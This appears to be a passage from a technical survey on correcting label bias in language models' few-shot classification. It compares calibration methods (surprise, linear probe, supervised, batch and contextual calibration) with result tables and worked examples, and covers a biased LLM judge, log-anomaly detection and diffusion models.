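Tan and colleagues train the network on labelled queries so that the corrected probabilities fit the correct answers. Unlike FACTUAL's network, theirs does not take the query as input. It computes the bias term only from the examples' labels and how well the model predicted them, which is a much more restrictive assumption than letting the bias vary freely.

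Even so, part of what the network learns may help predict the correct label. If the prompt contains the three training comments most similar to a new YouTube comment, and all three are spam, the new one is probably spam too. The examples' labels then influence the model and also predict the correct label, just as sentiment does for stance. Training on correct answers lets the network keep this useful information, whereas forcing equal use of the labels for each query would remove it.

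The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each prompt includes three examples chosen by word overlap with the query.

| Correction | Bias estimated | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Batch calibration | Once | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Linear correction fitted to labels | Once | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| "N/A" and similar inputs | For each query | 72.8% | 78.2% |
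| Batch calibration | For each query | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Linear correction fitted to labels | For each query | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Surprise calibration | For each query | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Surprise calibration raised average accuracy by 4.6 and 3.5 points over no correction on the two models. The linear correction with a single estimate is a better comparison because it uses the same number of labelled samples, and surprise calibration beat it by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger. Separate estimates for each query did no better than a single estimate when they relied on only five samples per class. The advantage over the single linear correction shrank to about half a point on the four hardest datasets when the prompt contained 10 or 15 examples.

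The size of the surprise seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. Tan and colleagues also trained a version that replaced every number with its sign, 1 or −1. The signs show which label each example had, but not how well the model predicted it. On SST-2, MRPC and QNLI, this version was 0.4 to 0.9 points less accurate, and on MNLI it was 0.7 points more accurate. Most of the benefit on these datasets therefore comes from the sequence of labels in the prompt.

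The method needs one run for each labelled training sample and one for each query, while using contentless inputs takes three runs per query. It therefore needs fewer runs only if there are more than half as many queries as training samples. For QNLI, with 5,000 training samples and 5,463 queries, it takes 10,463 runs instead of 16,389. For RTE, with 2,490 training samples and 277 queries, it takes 2,767 instead of 831.

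The trained network also works only on tasks with a fixed number of labels. In 2026, Dhar and colleagues wanted to use surprise calibration as a baseline across many tasks, but it did not generalise when they padded its input to fit different numbers of labels. Their own method also learns from the model's predictions on the solved examples, and it transfers to new tasks and models. However, it adjusts only the model's confidence in its answer, so it cannot correct a wrong label caused by the bias.

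## Errors that one factor per label cannot correct

A constant shift of the log-odds cannot correct a model that exaggerates the differences between inputs or ranks them backwards, and it cannot supply evidence the model lacks. A more flexible correction can fix some of these errors, but it requires estimating more from the labelled data.

### Slopes and matrices

Take one label as the reference, call it 0, and let $m_y(x) = \log\big(q(y \mid x)/q(0 \mid x)\big)$ be the observed log-odds of label $y$ against it. A general linear correction computes each new log-odds from all the old ones:

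$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = \sum_{y' \neq 0} W_{yy'}\, m_{y'}(x) + c(y)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of slopes and $c(y)$ is an offset for each label. Division is the special case in which $W$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with $c(y) = -\log\big(b(y)/b(0)\big)$. For 14 topics, division has 13 free parameters. Giving each label its own slope raises the number to 26, and using a full matrix raises it to 182.

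With two labels there is one slope and one offset. A slope above 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a slope between 0 and 1 pulls them towards even odds. Neither changes the ranking of the inputs, so the best cut-off is exactly as accurate as before. A negative slope reverses the ranking. Suppose a model has warm and cool reviews the wrong way round:

| Reviews | True probability of "Positive" | Observed probability | Observed log-odds | Corrected log-odds |
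|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 1.39 |
| Cool | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.41 | −1.39 |

If the two kinds of review are equally common, a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6 gives 20% accuracy. Any other cut-off assigns every review the same label, which gives 50% accuracy. A slope of −2.21 and an offset of −0.49 restore the true probabilities and raise accuracy to 80%.

Labels matter more for a slope than for a constant bias, whose fit uses only the label counts. Fitting a slope as well adds a second condition:

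$$\sum_{i:\, y_i = \text{Positive}} m(x_i) = \sum_{i} m(x_i)\; p(\text{Positive} \mid x_i)$$

The left side depends on which reviews are labeled "Positive", not just on how many. Randomly shuffling the labels would therefore bring the fitted slope close to zero, so the slope shows whether the model's probabilities distinguish the classes at all.

### Learning the slopes from a few examples

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Wireless Symbol Detection via In-Context Learning* (Abbas, Kar and Chen, 2024) describes an early method of this kind, linear probe calibration. It uses the same formula as contextual calibration, $\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b})$, but learns $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ from labelled samples instead of setting them from the input "N/A". Because the formula takes probabilities rather than their logarithms, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 has the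 same effect as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, although only the first roughly doubles the odds.

Abbas and colleagues had language models identify which of eight symbols a noisy radio signal carried. For eight labels, linear probe calibration uses a matrix and constants containing 72 numbers, which they fitted on the prompt's own examples, at most a few dozen. With 32 examples, the average gap between Llama-2 7B's confidence and accuracy was 0.234 before calibration. Linear probe calibration reduced it to 0.117, but so did contextual calibration, which does not use labels to fit its correction.

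*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents supervised calibration, which fits one slope and one offset per label to the log-odds. The method also needs no labels beyond those in the prompt, because it builds smaller prompts from some of the examples and has the model classify the rest. Four examples yield 12 ordered prompts of two examples each, and each prompt leaves two texts to classify, giving 24 labelled predictions. Because these predictions come from only four texts, they contain far less information than 24 independent samples.

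The method limits overfitting in two ways. It penalises corrections that give the same text different probabilities under different prompts. It also limits how far the slope can move from 1 and the offset from 0, and this limit is tighter when the model classifies the left-out examples well. With two labels, the method allows a negative slope only if the model gets fewer than half of those examples right. To classify a new input, it averages the corrected predictions from many of the shorter prompts.

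The table gives averages over seven datasets with four examples and nine datasets with eight examples. Each cell lists the averages for the uncorrected model, batch calibration and supervised calibration.

| Model | Examples | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 4 | 53.5, 67.7, 68.7 | 68.0, 74.7, 70.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4 | 67.6, 68.7, 71.3 | 72.9, 74.1, 73.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 72.2, 68.6, 72.8 | 77.0, 73.2, 75.6 |
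| Qwen2 7B | 8 | 47.0, 60.9, 69.6 | 60.3, 68.6, 72.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 8 | 60.8, 60.5, 68.7 | 66.6, 66.6, 71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 61.9, 60.2, 72.8 | 68.3, 66.4, 75.5 |

With eight examples, supervised calibration was clearly ahead on both measures. With four, it had the highest macro-F1 but never the highest accuracy.

Part of the gain may come from averaging over many prompts, which the other methods did not do. To isolate the effect of the slopes, Gundem and colleagues also fitted a version with all slopes fixed at 1, leaving only the offsets to adjust. On SST-5, which grades film reviews from very negative to very positive, Qwen2 with eight examples was 24.3% accurate without correction, 22.3% with offsets alone and 43.5% with slopes and offsets.

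They attribute this gain to reversing the model's ranking. But the slope they report for "negative" against "very negative" is −0.19, so a tenfold rise in the observed odds lowers the corrected odds by only about a third. The correction mostly discards the model's ranking of these two labels rather than reversing it. Offsets alone did worse than no correction, which suggests that eight examples were too few to estimate them well, not that no offsets could have helped. For the other two models, contextual calibration, which only shifts the log-odds, was more accurate on SST-5 than supervised calibration (50.1% against 45.9% for Llama-2 and 54.2% against 48.5% for Mistral), though its macro-F1 was much lower.

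The safeguards seem necessary. In a test of the method's components, fitting without them raised macro-F1 from 63.4 to 69.5 but lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.9%. With both safeguards, macro-F1 was 74.6 and accuracy was 78.8%. The averaging is slow. With eight examples in the prompt, classifying 256 inputs took 43 to 260 seconds, depending on the number of shorter prompts, compared with 11 seconds for batch calibration.

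### Irrelevant text that shrinks the log-odds

Slopes other than 1 also occur when a prompt contains irrelevant text. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without a random sentence from Wikipedia. If $m$ is the log-odds of "Yes" without the sentence, the log-odds with it were roughly

$$m_{\text{text}} \approx a\,m + b$$

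For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. This line explained 90% of the variance. With the added sentence, the model answers "Yes" only if $m$ exceeds 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to an original probability of 0.87.

Wang and colleagues suggest a rough explanation. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so the sentence takes weight from the image and the question. If the image and question keep a share $\lambda$ of the weight, and the sentence on its own would produce log-odds $m_C$, the resulting log-odds are approximately $\lambda m + (1-\lambda)m_C$. The slope is therefore $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1.

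The wording around an added sentence can affect accuracy more than the sentence itself. On MME, a benchmark of varied visual questions, Qwen2-VL-7B was 87.6% accurate without added text and 87.8% accurate with a neutrally presented sentence. When the prompt described the sentence as possibly related to the image, accuracy fell to 60.1%.

To reverse the effect, Wang and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ on some questions and computed $(m_{\text{text}} - b)/a$ on others. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on four benchmarks.

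| Benchmark | No added text | Added text | Corrected, same benchmark | Corrected, estimate from POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.1% | 78.0% | 84.6% | – |
| AMBER | 82.7% | 74.9% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| MME | 78.7% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| GQA | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

A correction without a slope would achieve the same gains. Dividing by a positive $a$ never changes the sign of the log-odds, so the corrected answers depend only on $b$. With the POPE values above, multiplying the odds of "Yes" by about 2.85 would produce the same answers. The slope does affect the confidence and the estimation of $b$. Averaging the change in log-odds would give $b + (a-1)\bar{m}$, where $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$, which equals $b$ only if $\bar{m}$ is zero.

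The estimates transferred much better between datasets than those of Bhatt and Ivanova, probably because the method compares versions of the same question, as PriDe does, so differences in content between benchmarks matter less. But the correction is meant to recover the answer the model gives without the sentence, whether or not that answer is right.

It is also unclear how much accuracy there was to recover. When Wang and colleagues measured accuracy from LLaVA's generated answers, the same kind of sentence lowered it by only 0.3 points on POPE. The linear relation was also weaker when the added text was relevant to the question, accounting for as little as 36% of the variance, probably because relevant text provides different evidence for each question.

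### A judge with skewed examples

Some evaluations use a language model as a judge that accepts or rejects another model's answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied how the examples in a judge's prompt affect its verdicts. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. The 200 answers per dataset stayed fixed, and only the four solved examples in the judge's prompt changed. People accepted 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA.

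| Examples with the verdict "accept" | NExT-QA, accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance greatly inflated the acceptance rate, but an equal skew towards rejection did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so an accepting skew adds to this bias, while a rejecting skew must first cancel it.

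In the product model, this would mean that two bias terms multiply. Suppose the judge's own preference for "Yes" is 3 to 1 and the skew multiplies or divides it by 3. The total bias is then 9 to 1 with accepting examples, 3 to 1 with balanced ones and 1 to 1 with rejecting ones. The judge should accept too many answers even with balanced examples, but its acceptance rate with them was within 2.5 points of the human rate, so this explanation does not fit the results well. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would have allowed a direct test.

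The product model can also produce a one-sided effect when the answers' probabilities are unevenly distributed around 0.5. A skew of 3 to 1 moves the cut-off from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, depending on its direction. If 30% of the answers have probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 and hardly any lie between 0.5 and 0.75, moving the cut-off to 0.25 changes 30% of the verdicts, while moving it to 0.75 changes almost none.

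The results for the two balanced sets are harder to explain by a shift in the log-odds alone. If changing the examples did nothing else, every answer the judge accepted under the prompt with the lower acceptance rate would also be accepted under the other. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted 111 answers with set A and 110 with set B, so only one verdict should differ. But with set B, it accepted six more answers that people had accepted and seven fewer that people had rejected, so at least 13 verdicts changed. The same happened on MSVD-QA, with 12 more correct acceptances and three fewer wrong ones. The examples must have changed how the judge ranked the answers, so no single shift can convert one prompt's verdicts into the other's.

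The size of the asymmetry is less certain because each skew had only one set of examples, and the accepting set also had a different mix of question types.

### Imbalance with another cause

A model can also overuse a label because it lacks the evidence to choose correctly. In *TriCalRAG*, a benchmark for diagnosing computer faults, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) used contextual and batch calibration to test whether label bias explained skewed predictions. The models decided whether five consecutive lines of a system log showed an anomaly, and half of the cases did. The prompt contained no examples, two fixed examples, or the three most similar past incidents with their labels.

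Patel and colleagues called predictions degenerate if a model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the cases as anomalies. For each prompt type, the table shows how many of the eight combinations of two models and four datasets gave degenerate predictions.

| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
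| Similar past incidents | 0 | 2 | 0 |

They conclude that correcting a fixed preference for one label does not reproduce the benefit of similar incidents. This is true of the two corrections they tried, but it does not rule out label bias. When the scores are very uneven, batch calibration can miss the cut-off that would balance the predictions. If nine in ten cases give a label a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.10, the average is about 0.90. Batch calibration uses that average as the cut-off, so nine in ten cases still get the same label. An even split would not have shown that label bias was the cause either, because balanced predictions can be wrong.

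The differences between datasets are better evidence against a single fixed preference for one label. Without examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported anomalies in 92% of cases on BGL and 86% on Thunderbird, but in only 11% on HDFS and 18% on OpenStack. The share across all four datasets was 51.8%, so a bias term estimated from that share would have corrected almost nothing. On each dataset, Llama 3.1 70B erred in the same direction as Claude Haiku 4.5.

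Similar past incidents helped Claude most on BGL. The published rates imply that they cut its false alarms from 63 to 10, and that it detected all 75 anomalies with or without them. HDFS remained difficult. Its labels apply to whole blocks of data, whose log lines can be scattered, so the five lines in the prompt may not contain the evidence of a fault, and rescaling the label probabilities cannot supply missing evidence.

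### Collapse in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA fill in masked words over several steps, so a user can get a label either by comparing the label probabilities after a single pass or by letting the model generate the answer. Guo and Yuan found that a correction can work when labels are chosen by comparing probabilities but fail when the model generates the answer.

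Applying the contextual calibration estimate before each generation step in three diffusion models repaired only 4 of 96 conditions, though not all 96 had collapsed onto one label beforehand. In one success, the share of reviews that LLaDA labelled "positive" fell from 89% to 51%. But when the label words were "circle" and "square", all three models still answered "circle" at least 99% of the time. In another condition, the correction overshot and reduced the share of "safe" answers from 60% to 23%.

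The bias estimate was part of the problem, since contextual calibration had also failed in a single pass in most of the collapsed conditions. In one case, however, generation clearly lost information. With the labels "true" and "false", LLaDA-Instruct was 65% to 94% accurate in a single pass, depending on the number of examples, but generated "true" 69% to 99% of the time. Such a large difference was unusual. In 88% of 1,502 conditions across diffusion and ordinary models, the share of answers with the first label differed by less than 10 percentage points between a single pass and generation.

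With four labels, the choice of estimate mattered even more. Guo and Yuan tested seven models on news topics and counted a condition as collapsed if one label received at least 70% of the answers. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed single-pass conditions, and contextual calibration repaired 49. A repaired condition can still be inaccurate. In an earlier test with three new pairs of label words, batch calibration restored the balance in all 298 collapsed conditions but raised accuracy to 70% or more in only 207.

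Two versions of another diffusion model, Dream, failed differently, never generating any of the four label words when the prompt contained 12 or more examples. Dividing the label probabilities cannot correct an answer that isn't one of the labels. However, one can ignore the generated text and use the single-pass probabilities, which batch calibration usually rebalanced.

### When the model returns only text

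Some models write out their reasoning and return an answer without any probabilities. Dividing by a bias term cannot change such an answer, because there are no probabilities to divide. The same is true of the single labels that FACTUAL receives.

Running the model repeatedly gives an estimate of the observed distribution. If 14 of 20 runs answer "Positive", the estimate is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. If the bias favors "Positive" by 3 to 1, the corrected label is "Positive" only when the observed probability is above 0.75. The interval includes 0.75, so 20 runs are too few to determine the label. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 525 runs for this one review. A label that never appears gets an estimate of zero, which stays zero after dividing by any bias.

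Reasoning causes a further problem. If $r$ is a possible reasoning text, the probability of a label is an average over all such texts:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the unbiased probability of "Positive" is 0.8 after half of the reasoning texts and 0.2 after the other half, so the correct average is 0.5. If the model's bias triples the odds of "Positive" when it writes the final answer, the two probabilities become 0.923 and 0.429, with an average of 0.676. Dividing the odds of that average by 3 gives a probability of 0.41, not 0.5. The product model holds for each reasoning text but not for the average, which is all that repeated sampling can estimate. A bias in the reasoning itself would add another error.

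If the aim is only to estimate how common each label is, labelled samples can correct the counts. Let $t$ be the rate at which a judge accepts good answers and $f$ the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If it accepts a share $r$ of a new batch, the estimated share of good answers is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

With the examples skewed towards acceptance, the judge in the study by Ahmad and colleagues accepted 106 of 113 good answers on NExT-QA and 66 of 87 bad ones, so $t$ is 0.938 and $f$ is 0.759. If it accepted 80% of a new batch, the estimated share of good answers would be 23%, and if it accepted 86%, the estimate would be 56.5%. Each percentage point in the judge's acceptance rate moves the estimate by 5.6 points, and sampling errors in $t$ and $f$ add to the uncertainty. With set B of the balanced examples, each point moves the estimate by only 3.3 points. The formula also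 assumes that $t$ and $f$ stay the same in the new batch.

The corrected count does not show which verdicts are wrong. Among the original 200 answers, 62% of those the judge accepted were good, compared with 25% of those it rejected. The judge's verdict is still the more likely label in both cases, so these labelled samples would correct the reported total without changing any verdict.
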